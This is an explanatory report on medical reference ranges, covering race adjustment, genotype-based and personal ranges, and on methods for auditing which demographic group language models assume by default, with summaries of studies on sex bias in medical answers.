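A later decision to correct past waiting times affected patients more than the new equation did. From July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, barred hospitals from submitting race-adjusted estimates. After six months, OPTN reported that the number of Black patients added to the waiting list had barely changed, from 6,605 before the policy to 6,629 after it. From January 2023, hospitals had to review their lists and restore the waiting time that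 Black candidates had lost.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues found that 21,119 kidney transplant candidates had received a median of 1.7 extra years of waiting time by June 2025, as reported in HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026). They linked the policy to about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black patients, according to the American Kidney Fund's summary.

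Restoring waiting time required old laboratory records, which many patients lacked. At the transplant centre described in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 of 274 eligible Black patients got waiting time back, and 104 did not because the centre didn't have the necessary results.

### Lung volumes and white blood cells

Doctors test lung function by comparing how much air a person can blow out with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. In 2012, an international group called the Global Lung Function Initiative published equations that also used race. The expected amount was lower for Black people than for White people, so the same result looked healthier in a Black patient. The group later released a race-neutral version, which the American Thoracic Society recommended in 2023.

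Diao and colleagues projected the consequences for the United States in *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (2024). The change could reclassify 12.5 million people. Diagnoses of impairment without airway obstruction would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Yearly disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans.

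A diagnosis of impairment can bring treatment or compensation, but it can also keep someone out of a physically demanding job, so neither the old equations nor the new ones are better for everyone. Both predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well. These figures are projections and don't show how many patients will be better or worse off.

A gene can replace race in defining the reference group for counts of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. Many people of African ancestry have low counts by ordinary standards, in large part because of a gene variant that removes the Duffy antigen, a protein, from red blood cells. People with two copies of the variant, known as Duffy-null, keep more neutrophils in their tissues and fewer in their blood, and More and colleagues report no higher risk of infection.

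The variant makes up 96% of copies of the gene in sub-Saharan Africa and 0.06% in people of European ancestry. Rappoport and colleagues put it at 82% among African Americans. If people inherit the two copies independently, about 67% of African Americans are Duffy-null (0.82 × 0.82), so a lower range for all Black Americans would be wrong for about one in three of them. It also wouldn't help a Duffy-null patient whose records list another ethnicity. A genotype-based range solves both problems, but the mechanism in Arab populations is less clear, and the variant can't account for the lower white-cell counts that Rappoport and colleagues found in healthy Asian patients.

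Van Driest and colleagues (2021) measured one harm of ignoring the genotype. Of 35 African American patients who had a bone marrow biopsy solely because of a low white-cell count, 34 were Duffy-null, and 33 of those 34 had normal results. A genetic test beforehand might have spared most of them an invasive procedure. This is evidence of harm from the old range, but showing how patients fare once a hospital adopts the new one would take a separate study.

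### A range for one person

The narrowest group is the patient alone. Many blood values stay close to a personal set point, so a change can matter even if the result remains within the population's range. If a woman's haemoglobin falls from its usual 14.5 g/dL to 12.3, it is still above WHO's cut-off for anaemia, but it has dropped by about 15% and her doctor may want to know why.

Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers*, tested personal ranges on nearly 2 billion measurements from more than 1.6 million people. For several red-cell measurements, results varied only about 0.2 to 0.6 times as much within a person as between people. For sodium, potassium, glucose and calcium, the ratio was about 0.7 to 1.2, so a personal range adds less.

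A range based only on a person's own results has two weaknesses. If the person was already ill when the record began, the illness becomes part of the baseline. A short record also gives a poor estimate of how much the person normally varies. Suppose someone's haemoglobin is stable apart from random variation, and a doctor calculates a 95% range from five results as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. The next result will fall outside that range about 15% of the time, three times as often as intended. With 30 results, the figure drops to about 6%.

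Shah and colleagues built a compromise called NORMA, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained to predict a patient's next result from earlier ones. To produce a range, NORMA predicts that result assuming it will be normal by the population's standard. The patient's history shifts and narrows the range, while the assumption keeps it tied to values seen in healthy people. The range stops narrowing after about 30 results.

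They tested it on three sets of patients whose data they hadn't used for training. The table shows the share of results each method flagged as abnormal.

| Patients | Population range | NORMA | Purely personal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli outpatients | 29.6% | 39.1% | 46.8% |
| US intensive care patients | 50.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% |
| South Korean surgical patients | 35.1% | 42.5% | 57.0% |

More flags are worthwhile if they identify people in danger. In the Israeli data, flags from a purely personal range had essentially no association with later death, while flags from NORMA and the population range were associated with it to a similar degree. NORMA was no better overall at ranking patients by their risk of death. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.752, compared with 0.758 for the population range and 0.748 for the personal range.

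The case for NORMA rests on patients whom the methods classify differently, who are the ones to focus on if Roth and Tolbert are right. Of every 100 Israeli patients who were normal by the population range but abnormal by NORMA, 30 died during the ten-year study period and 46 developed chronic kidney disease. When purely personal ranges were used instead of NORMA, the figures were 24 and 39.

That advantage is modest, and part of it may arise because NORMA flags fewer results. It flagged 12 of every 100 results that the population range classified as normal, while the personal range flagged 27. A method that flags fewer results usually has a higher share of correct flags but misses more cases, as NORMA did. About half of NORMA's flags came before the population range also flagged the patient, with a median lead of 8.7 months. A trial would be needed to show whether an earlier warning leads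 to better treatment.

### How far a language model should narrow the group

A language model can write a plausible range for any combination of traits, such as 70-year-old Turkish women who smoke and live at 1,500 metres. The right check here is Reichenbach's condition that reliable figures exist for the group. If they don't, the model should give the range for the nearest group that has been studied, name that group, and indicate whether the other traits tend to raise or lower the result. A precise-looking range for the full combination would be made up, and the user would have no way to tell.

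A designer should let a model change a threshold for a group only if a guideline does so or there is evidence that people between the two thresholds are well. Good data on the group's typical values aren't enough. The haemoglobin gap between Black and White women is well documented, but a model that lowered the anaemia cut-off for a Black user could lead her to skip a test for iron deficiency. A separate cut-off is justified in pregnancy because doctors know why haemoglobin falls and WHO has set one.

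Where a racial label stands in for something measurable, the model can suggest measuring that directly. For a low neutrophil count, it can mention Duffy-null status as a possible harmless cause and suggest that the user ask about a test for it. For a borderline eGFR, it can suggest a cystatin C test. For a raised creatine kinase, it can ask about recent exercise and explain that the usual UK limits come from White people and are too low for many Black patients. The model can do all this without guessing the user's race, a practice covered in a later section.

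Estimates of kidney function need particular care because textbooks and web pages from before 2021 contain the race multiplier. A model that learned from them may apply it when a user mentions being Black, and the answer will look well tailored to that user. An auditor can check by asking the model to estimate kidney function for the 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL, describing him once as Black and once as White. If the estimates differ, the model is using an outdated equation.

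Users also paste in their own past results and ask whether the latest one is normal for them. Five earlier values are enough to describe a trend but too few to establish a personal range. For the woman whose haemoglobin fell from 14.5 to 12.3, a good answer would give the usual cut-off for non-pregnant women, point out the drop, and suggest showing both results to a doctor. If her earlier results had varied between 13.1 and 13.6, they would not justify calling a new result of 13.0 abnormal.

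## Testing which group a model has assumed

The kidney test in the previous section looks for an error that the auditor already suspects. A more general audit starts with a question that names no group and finds out which group the model's answer fits. It compares that answer with those the same model gives once the question does name a group. There are five steps:

1. Pick questions whose correct answers differ between groups.
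2. Write each question once without a group (the unmarked prompt) and once for each group (the marked prompts).
3. Put every prompt to the model many times.
4. Measure which group's marked answers are closest to the unmarked ones.
5. Calculate how uncertain the result is.

### Writing the prompts

For haemoglobin, the unmarked prompt could be "What is the lower limit of normal for haemoglobin?" The marked prompts would specify the reference population by adding only "in men", "in non-pregnant women" or "in the first trimester of pregnancy". To test which user the model assumes, the auditor would instead describe the person asking ("I'm a woman") and leave the question unchanged. The two tests can give different results, so the auditor needs to run them separately.

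Unmarked prompts often contain clues to a group. The spelling "haemoglobin" suggests a British user and "hemoglobin" an American one, and units or currencies can also suggest a country. An auditor can try both spellings and check whether the answers change. Telling the model to be neutral can also affect the results. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a study of cultural values, told models in its unmarked condition to answer without adopting a culture or persona. Few ordinary users write that, so the results may not match the answers they get.

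There are also many ways to indicate a group in a prompt. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ones, which combine forms of address such as "You are a…" with labels such as "a Hispanic woman" or names such as "Ms. Garcia". *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) tested seven models on seven datasets and found that the wording of demographic prompts strongly influenced the results, so an audit should use several wordings of each prompt.

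### Collecting and sorting the answers

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into a language model's choice of words. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* used a temperature of 1.0 and drew up to 20 answers to each questionnaire item. Even 20 answers are rather few for finding a default. If half of them fit men, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, compared with about 10 for 100 answers.

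Setting the temperature to zero makes the model take the most probable option at every step. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this hides the variation in its answers instead of removing it. Suppose a model would normally answer 13.0 g/dL 55% of the time and 12.0 the other 45%. At temperature zero it would answer 13.0 every time, and the audit would show a uniform male default that users don't experience.

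Each prompt should start a new conversation in the product that people use, with memory of earlier chats switched off. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to choose between options. The model refused in 74 of 720 attempts through the developer interface, but never through a command-line tool for subscribers. The difference came at least partly from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model.

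The auditor then sorts the answers into four types: a figure with no group named, a figure with a statement of whom it applies to, several figures for different groups, and a question back to the user. Only the first type silently assumes a group. The audit should report the share of each type, because a model may have a strong default that few users encounter. For example, if a model gives both the men's and the women's limits in 90 of 100 answers, the other ten may all give the men's limit without saying so, but most users would still see both.

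### A simple distance measure

For a single answer, the distance is the gap between the unmarked figure and a group's figure. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, used this measure to compare models' ratings of texts with those of different groups of people. It extends easily to many answers:

d(g) = (|u₁ − m₁| + |u₂ − m₂| + … + |uₙ − mₙ|) ÷ n

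Here u₁ to uₙ are the unmarked answers, sorted from lowest to highest, and m₁ to mₙ are the same number of marked answers for group g, sorted the same way. Statisticians call this the earth mover's distance because it is the smallest average shift needed to turn the unmarked answers into the marked ones. For haemoglobin, the distance is in g/dL.

The table shows three invented models, each with 50 unmarked answers that name no group. To keep the arithmetic simple, when the prompt names a group, all three always answer 13.0 for men, 12.0 for non-pregnant women and 11.0 for the first trimester. An unmarked answer matches a group if it is within 0.2 of that group's figure.

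| Model | Unmarked answers | Distance to men | Distance to women | Distance to first trimester | Answers that match a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.0 (38 times), 12.5 (4), 12.0 (8) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | Men 76%, women 16% |
| B | 12.5 (50) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | None |
| C | 13.0 (25), 12.0 (25) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Men 50%, women 50% |

Model A answers for men by default without saying so. Model B's answer blends groups and fits none of them, so it would wrongly worry a woman with a haemoglobin of 12.3 and wrongly reassure a man with 12.7.

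Model C has the same distances as model B, but each of its answers is right for one sex, and a user gets one or the other at random. Distance alone can't distinguish the two models, so an audit should also report how many answers match each group.

A range can also mix limits from different groups. A haemoglobin range of "12.0 to 17.5 g/dL" could combine a lower limit for women with an upper limit for men. A man with 12.5 would then be told he is in range when he is mildly anaemic. Auditors should check both limits, because an audit of the lower limit alone would record a female default.

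The closest group may also be a poor match. If the audit covered only men and women, a model that always answered 11.0 would count as closest to women, although its answer would be 1.0 away from the value for women. A sensible rule is to report a default only if most unmarked answers match one group and that group is clearly closer than the others.

#### Questions answered on a scale

The earth mover's distance also works for questions where a group has a spread of opinions rather than a single correct figure. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used it to compare 23 models with people who had rated texts on five-point scales. In one example from the paper, four men rated a Reddit comment 2, 2, 3 and 3 for offensiveness and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5, so the two groups had the same average, 2.5, but different spreads.

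When no group was specified, Llama 70B put nearly all its probability on ratings of 3 and 4, for an average of about 3.5. That average is equally far from the men's and the women's. But the earth mover's distance is 0.97 points to the men's ratings and 1.45 to the women's, because the women disagreed much more with each other. Eight people are far too few to establish a default, but the example shows that comparing averages can miss differences in how ratings are spread.

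#### Marked answers can be stereotypes

When a prompt names a group, the model's answers may not reflect what that group is like. Occhipinti and colleagues found that Black raters scored offensiveness 0.052 above the overall average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but telling a model to answer as a Black person raised its ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were very close to the average, yet a female profile raised ratings by 0.039 in the models trained to follow instructions.

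An audit should compare a model's answers to questions that name no group with both published values and the model's own answers to questions that name one. Suppose a model answers 11.5 both when asked about women and when no group is named, but the published value for women is different. The model assumes women by default, and its figure for women is wrong.

### How uncertain the result is

In the example, 76% of model A's 50 answers match men, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 86%. Its answers are also 0.6 g/dL closer to men than to women, with an interval of about 0.4 to 0.8. An auditor can calculate such intervals with a bootstrap, which draws thousands of new sets of 50 from the original answers, with repeats allowed, and records how much the result varies.

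Those intervals apply to one wording of one question. A claim about the model's general default needs many questions, and repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence. The usual correction is:

effective number of answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (answers per question − 1) × ρ)

The symbol ρ (rho) stands for the correlation between answers to the same question, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose an auditor collects 50 answers to each of 20 questions, 60% of the 1,000 answers fit men, and ρ is 0.8. The effective number of independent answers is about 25. The margin of error is therefore 19 percentage points, not the 3 points that 1,000 independent answers would give, so the data wouldn't establish a male default.

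The bootstrap should therefore resample whole questions, keeping each question's wordings and answers together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrases, and *evalci* (2026), a software library, does it for repeated answers. The library also corrects for the number of comparisons. This matters when an audit covers many groups, because some differences will look significant by chance.

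Adding questions usually reduces error more than repeating the same ones. On a large multiple-choice test, Messing found that asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spreading the same number of calls across more questions and wordings. In two other applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they left out variation from sources such as prompt wording and the choice of judge.

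Comparing marked and unmarked answers question by question also reduces error, because differences between questions, such as how hard they are or how large their figures are, cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired differences for comparing two models, and the same reasoning applies to two versions of a prompt.

Another check is to run two batches of the unmarked prompt and measure the distance between them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind. Two batches of 50 answers from model C would be about 0.08 g/dL apart on average by chance, so a distance of that size between an unmarked and a marked prompt would not be evidence that the marking changed the answers.

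### Placebo details

Any added text can change a model's answer, even if it is irrelevant to the question. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that telling a model its name or favourite colour could lower its performance by almost 30 percentage points. So when a model answers differently after a group is named in the prompt, the extra words alone may be the reason.

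A placebo prompt serves as a control for cultural cues by adding a detail that should not affect the answer. In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) gave four models both cultural and irrelevant cues. The responses of every model except GPT-4 varied significantly with both kinds of cue.

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), Schäfer, Combs and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments and the politeness of 3,717 emails on a five-point scale. They also had ratings of each text from three people whose gender, race, age, occupation and education were known.

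The demographic prompts told the model it was a person with one rater's traits. The placebo prompts gave it a height, a star sign, a house number, a favourite colour and something it enjoyed, such as food or sleep. The unmarked prompts described either no person or a person of any gender, race, age, occupation and education, and these two versions gave similar results. The table shows how far, on average, the added details moved the ratings from those under the unmarked prompts.

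| Task and model | Demographic details | Placebo details |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Offensiveness, Claude | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Politeness, GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Politeness, Claude | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The irrelevant "placebo" details changed the ratings more than the demographic details did in three of the four comparisons. Schäfer and colleagues still conclude that demographic details have a more systematic effect, because the size of the change varied with the trait, whereas they saw no notable differences between placebo values.

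The detailed figures only partly support them. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings moved by 0.29 for a non-binary person, compared with 0.18 for a man and 0.20 for a woman, but they also moved by 0.29 for a person whose star sign was Cancer. The result for age is more convincing. Claude's politeness ratings moved by 0.16 for people aged 18 to 24 and by 0.26 for the oldest group, while no placebo value moved them by more than 0.21.

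Schäfer and colleagues also compared the unmarked ratings with those of the human raters. Both models' ratings were closer to White raters' than to Black raters', by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. Their politeness ratings were also 0.36 to 0.48 points closer to those of people with degrees than to those of people who hadn't finished high school, but the second group supplied only 76 of the 11,151 ratings. Gender made no significant difference.

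All the traits together explained less than 2% of the variation in distance, and Schäfer and colleagues found no single default persona. They ran each experiment only once.

Sun and colleagues, who tested nine models, and Occhipinti and colleagues also found the gap between White and Black raters, so it doesn't depend on one choice of model. But all three studies used the same collection of American ratings, so they don't confirm the result independently. A gap in judgements of rudeness also doesn't show which group a model assumes when it answers a question about a blood test.

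In the haemoglobin audit, a placebo prompt could add "in people whose house number is 45". If "in non-pregnant women" shifts the answers by 0.8 g/dL and the house number shifts them by 0.1, the group clearly matters. If both shift them by 0.4, auditors can't attribute the change to the group. To check that the audit can detect a default, auditors can tell the model in its system prompt that every question is about women. If the audit then finds no female default, something is wrong with the audit.

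### Rating how well an answer suits different users

Nobody can look up the correct answer for each group to a question such as "What book should I read next?" In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore generated answers without context and rated how well they would suit different users.

The researchers began with 3,580 questions from five collections that developers use to test models. Three models all classified 1,881 of these as needing more context. For each, the researchers generated follow-up questions and answers about the user, then had evaluators compare two models' responses. The extra context could reverse the result. Without it, machine evaluators preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. When both the models and the evaluators had it, the evaluators preferred GPT-4o by 68% to 32%.

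To look for defaults, Malaviya and colleagues ran a separate test with a pool of 23,935 questions. For each attribute, such as age or culture, they selected up to 1,000 questions where it mattered. GPT-4o answered these questions without context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for its relevance to each type of user, such as children, teenagers, young adults, middle-aged adults and seniors.

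The answers seemed to best suit Western users, people with middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. They also seemed to suit people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. This pattern resembles a WEIRD default, although the test covered only one model's answers.

People checked the ratings for 75 questions, 25 each on age, culture and economic situation. The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if people and the machine put the answers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for economic situation, so the apparent fit to young and middle-aged adults has the strongest support and the apparent fit to better-off users has the weakest. Malaviya and colleagues call the bias "potential" and say that firmer conclusions need better agreement.

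The rating method tests the assumed user more than the reference population. An answer about sleep could quote figures for adults and still get a high rating for teenagers because its tone and advice suit them. The distance measure is the better test where published values exist.

### Errors that create or hide a default

The same answer can be correct for more than one group. WHO sets the haemoglobin cut-off for anaemia at 12.0 g/dL for both non-pregnant women and children aged 12 to 14, so an answer of 12.0 doesn't show which group the model assumed. Asking for the upper limit of normal for alkaline phosphatase can distinguish them, because it is about three times as high for girls aged 11 to 14 as for non-pregnant women. An answer of 18 for the drinking age rules out the United States and Japan but still fits the United Kingdom and many other countries.

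A prompt can also create a default by forcing a choice. If an auditor adds "Answer with one number", a model that would normally give the limits for both sexes has to pick one, and the audit records a default that ordinary users would never see. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Claude Opus sometimes refused on the grounds that a single letter would distort a judgement that depends on the situation.

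One remedy is to let models answer "Equal" or "Depends", as *Mind the Gap* (2026) does for moral dilemmas. But *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" to a list of choices can itself make models abstain more often. Researchers also disagree about which way forced choices shift results, according to *GYROval* (2026). An open question, worded as a user would write it, avoids both problems and should be the main test. Forcing a single answer can still help as a separate condition, as in a test of countries described in a later section.

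A short program can extract a haemoglobin limit from an answer, but auditors often use another language model to classify longer, open-ended answers, and that model may have the same default as the one under test. A judge that treats American customs as universal may fail to flag that an answer about tipping applies only to the United States. Malaviya and colleagues used a different company's model as the rater, which avoids the bias of a model rating its own answers but not a default that both models share.

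Using several judge models gives a more reliable result than using one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time but with other judges only 76%. On a safety test, Messing found that differences connected with the judge accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall result. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each roughly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost.

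However, averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models generally resembled White, college-educated raters when no group was specified, so an audit also needs people from the groups concerned to check a sample of answers.

A model's answer when asked whom it had in mind is poor evidence of the group it assumed. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from a description of the situation, and their predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they actually did. Extra information raised this to 0.24, but other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behaviour better, at 0.35.

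Explanations after the fact are no more reliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess which text a teenager had written and later explain their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using some form of "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, but it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. A model that readily admits it assumed a man may just be giving a plausible reply.

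A single run isn't enough to tell whether an answer is the model's default or chance. Model A would answer 13.0 most of the time and model C half the time, so one answer of 13.0 doesn't distinguish them. Messing cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine percentage points in accuracy, even at temperature zero. The auditor should repeat the test on different days and record the date, model version, settings and full prompts, so that someone else can check whether the default is still there.

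## What tests show about sex and age in medical answers

The evidence only partly supports the common claim that language models assume an adult man unless told otherwise. When models make up a patient, they tend to produce middle-aged men, especially for heart disease. When they guess a patient's sex or diagnose symptoms, the default varies with the model and the illness. The tests show much less about age, because most of the prompts state the patient's age.

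### Making up a patient

In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025) asked two OpenAI models to play UK patients for medical students to practise with. The prompt didn't specify age, sex or ethnicity. Each model produced 250 patients, and the researchers inferred sex from first names. Men made up 64.7% of GPT-3.5's patients and 92.8% of GPT-4-mini's. Neither model produced anyone under 25 or over 56, although more than half the people in England and Wales are under 25 or at least 60.

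This result is the closest match to the popular claim that AI assumes an adult man, but each model answered the same prompt 250 times. GPT-4-mini gave 186 of its patients the first name John and 211 the surname Smith. It may have filled in a stock name, which then determined the patient's sex.

Tests on heart disease gave a similar result with more varied prompts. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) used ten prompt wordings to collect 1,000 invented cases of each of 15 conditions from both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Compared with US patient data, GPT-4 overrepresented men for 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o overrepresented men for 11, by an average of 19 points, and women for the other four.

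Part of this skew could arise because models describe the most likely patient every time. About 61% of American heart attack patients are men, so a model that did this would always describe a man, and GPT-4o did so 93% of the time. But such a model would always describe a woman for high blood pressure, because women are the majority of patients in both the US and China. Men are only about 49% of Americans with the condition, and GPT-4 made 88% of those patients male. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, reports a gap almost as wide. Men were 79.2% of the patients with high blood pressure that one model invented and 42.4% of those in national data.

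Newer models that reason before answering still have this problem. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, collected 36,000 invented US cases of 18 conditions from OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Both models exaggerated the share of patients from whichever sex has the disease more often. The share of women was too low by a median of 27 percentage points for o3-mini and 23 for DeepSeek-R1, but for some conditions it was more than 30 points too high. In 20 cases the researchers read closely, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned which groups a disease was "more prevalent in" but cited no figures.

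These results matter most to people who use models to write teaching cases. They are weaker evidence about how models answer patients' questions, because a model can invent a male heart patient and still give the right advice to someone who hasn't stated their sex.

### Guessing a patient's sex

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 short patient vignettes in which the patient's sex should not affect the first steps of diagnosis. They removed every reference to sex and told four models to answer with one word, "male" or "female". In a second experiment, they also let the models abstain. They gave each model each vignette ten times at each of three temperatures. The table shows the results at the middle temperature, and results at the other two were similar.

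| Model | Female, when forced to choose | Abstained, when allowed | Female, when allowed to abstain | Male, when allowed to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) | 70% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Three of the four models chose "female" more often, contrary to the popular claim. Tsintsiper and colleagues give ChatGPT's 70% a confidence interval of 66% to 75%, which is too narrow because it treats 500 answers about only 50 patients as independent. If answers to the same vignette have a correlation of 0.9, the 500 answers carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. ChatGPT's interval then widens to about 58% to 82% and Gemini's to about 23% to 49%, so both still show a skew. The intervals for Claude and DeepSeek include 50%.

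The assumed sex depended more on the specialty than on the model. All four models labelled every cardiology and urology patient male, and every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patient female. The paper's discussion describes cardiology patients as often female, which contradicts its results. The 50 vignettes covered 44 specialties, so most specialties had only one or two, and "every cardiology patient" may be a single invented person. Still, the cardiology result agrees with what Krieger and colleagues found for invented heart patients. A model's overall percentage also depends on the mix of illnesses, so adding urology cases would make all four models look more inclined to assume a man.

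Depression and anxiety disorders are about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men, so women are roughly 60% to 67% of patients. If a model may answer only "male" or "female", its best guess for these disorders is "female" every time. The test therefore can't establish the claim by Tsintsiper and colleagues that, given these rates, a constant "female" label must come from stereotypes in the training text and not from real disease rates. The harm comes if a model treats its guess as a fact about the patient.

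Most models didn't guess a sex when they were allowed to abstain. ChatGPT skewed most strongly towards women when it had to choose, but it abstained every time it could. The labels that models give when forced to choose may therefore never affect an ordinary reply.

Two of these studies also conflict directly. Tsintsiper and colleagues used the version of GPT-4o mini dated 18 July 2024. Veenhuizen and O'Malley's "GPT-4-mini" has the same date, so it is almost certainly the same model. Of the patients the model invented, 93% were men, but it labelled 70% of patients as women when other people had described them without stating a sex. No single default sex fits both results, so an auditor who ran only one of the tests would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

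### Diagnosing a patient whose sex is unknown

Comparing prompts that state a trait with prompts that omit it is a better test. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, did this with one set of symptoms: two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, nausea most mornings, and spots before the eyes. These suggest raised pressure inside the skull, which needs urgent investigation whatever the cause. The message ended by describing the writer as a 38-year-old man, a 38-year-old woman, or just 38 years old. Three models each answered every version 30 times.

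One possible cause is a tumour. Another is idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a rise in pressure with no visible cause. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men. The table shows how often each model recommended the emergency room and, for Gemini, how often it diagnosed IIH.

| Model and answer | Sex not stated | Man | Woman | Unlabelled answer is closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
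| Gemini 3.5 Flash, emergency room | 17% | 33% | 0% | Neither |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, IIH | 93% | 27% | 100% | Woman |
| GPT-5.4-mini, emergency room | 100% | 93% | 73% | Man |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, emergency room | 100% | 100% | 100% | Can't tell |

Gemini's default depends on which part of the answer the auditor measures. Its diagnoses for unlabelled patients were nearly the same as those for women, but its emergency referrals, 5 out of 30, were halfway between the 10 for men and none for women. The unlabelled answers don't look like a simple mix of the answers for men and women, because about half would have to come from the female set to match the referrals, but about 90% to match the diagnoses.

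It is reasonable to assume that a patient with IIH is a woman, but doing so can lead to worse advice. IIH can cause permanent loss of sight, so Wong argues that the diagnosis shouldn't make the case less urgent. Yet Gemini recommended an ordinary doctor's appointment to every 38-year-old woman. Many of the replies to women recommended "urgent evaluation", so the gap in practice may be smaller than the gap in referral rates.

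GPT-5.4-mini seems to treat unlabelled patients more like men than women, but the evidence is weak. It sent all 30 unlabelled patients to the emergency room, compared with 28 of 30 men and 22 of 30 women. The difference between unlabelled patients and women is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005), but the difference between men and women could be (p = 0.08). The rate for unlabelled patients was also higher than the rate for men, so the model may be more cautious when it knows less about the patient.

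Wong included a patient of unstated sex only at age 38, and Claude sent everyone of that age to the emergency room, so the data can't show whether its default answer matches its answer for men or for women. A 25-year-old of unstated sex would have been a better test, because at that age Claude sent 97% of men but only 7% of women.

Wong tested one set of symptoms in one wording, required a diagnosis and an action in a fixed format, and did not let the models ask questions. The three models are their makers' cheaper ones, chosen because symptom checkers are likely to use them. The results show that defaults can differ between models released around the same time, but different symptoms might reverse those defaults.

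Some larger studies include a version without labels but can't identify a default. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a sex and a race to the start of 150 US medical exam questions, and found that 20.3% of six models' answers differed from their answers to the original questions. But the original questions often state the patient's sex, so they are not truly unlabelled. The added text also gave an age of 45 unless the program recognised an age in the question. One altered question began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman", and a model may change its answer to that only because the wording is confusing.

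*MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4.1's reasoning when a question used its original pronouns, the opposite ones, or "they". The reasoning was about equally similar between each pair of versions, with average scores of 0.84 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The original pronouns are "he" in some questions and "she" in others, so these averages don't show whether the reasoning for "they" is closer to the reasoning for "he" or for "she". Sorting the same answers by pronoun would show this.

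### How much the patient's sex changes the answer

A silent default matters only if stating the patient's sex would change the model's answer. In their third experiment, Tsintsiper and colleagues asked each model for the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each vignette. At the middle temperature setting, the two lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model.

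Chance clearly explains part of this apparently large effect of sex. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the average overlap between ChatGPT's male and female lists fell from 0.76 to 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, and more randomness shouldn't make a patient's sex more relevant. The experiment didn't compare two sets of answers for the same sex, which would have shown how much the lists differ by chance alone. Tsintsiper and colleagues could also have tested the default by asking for diagnoses for the vignettes with no sex stated.

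Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, took real emergency department records from Boston, added invented names, and made 9,346 pairs that differed only in the patient's sex and name. Five models rated the urgency of each case on a five-level scale. In a "blind" condition, the researchers removed the name, age and sex, which should leave the two versions of a case identical, so differences between their ratings can be used to estimate the role of chance.

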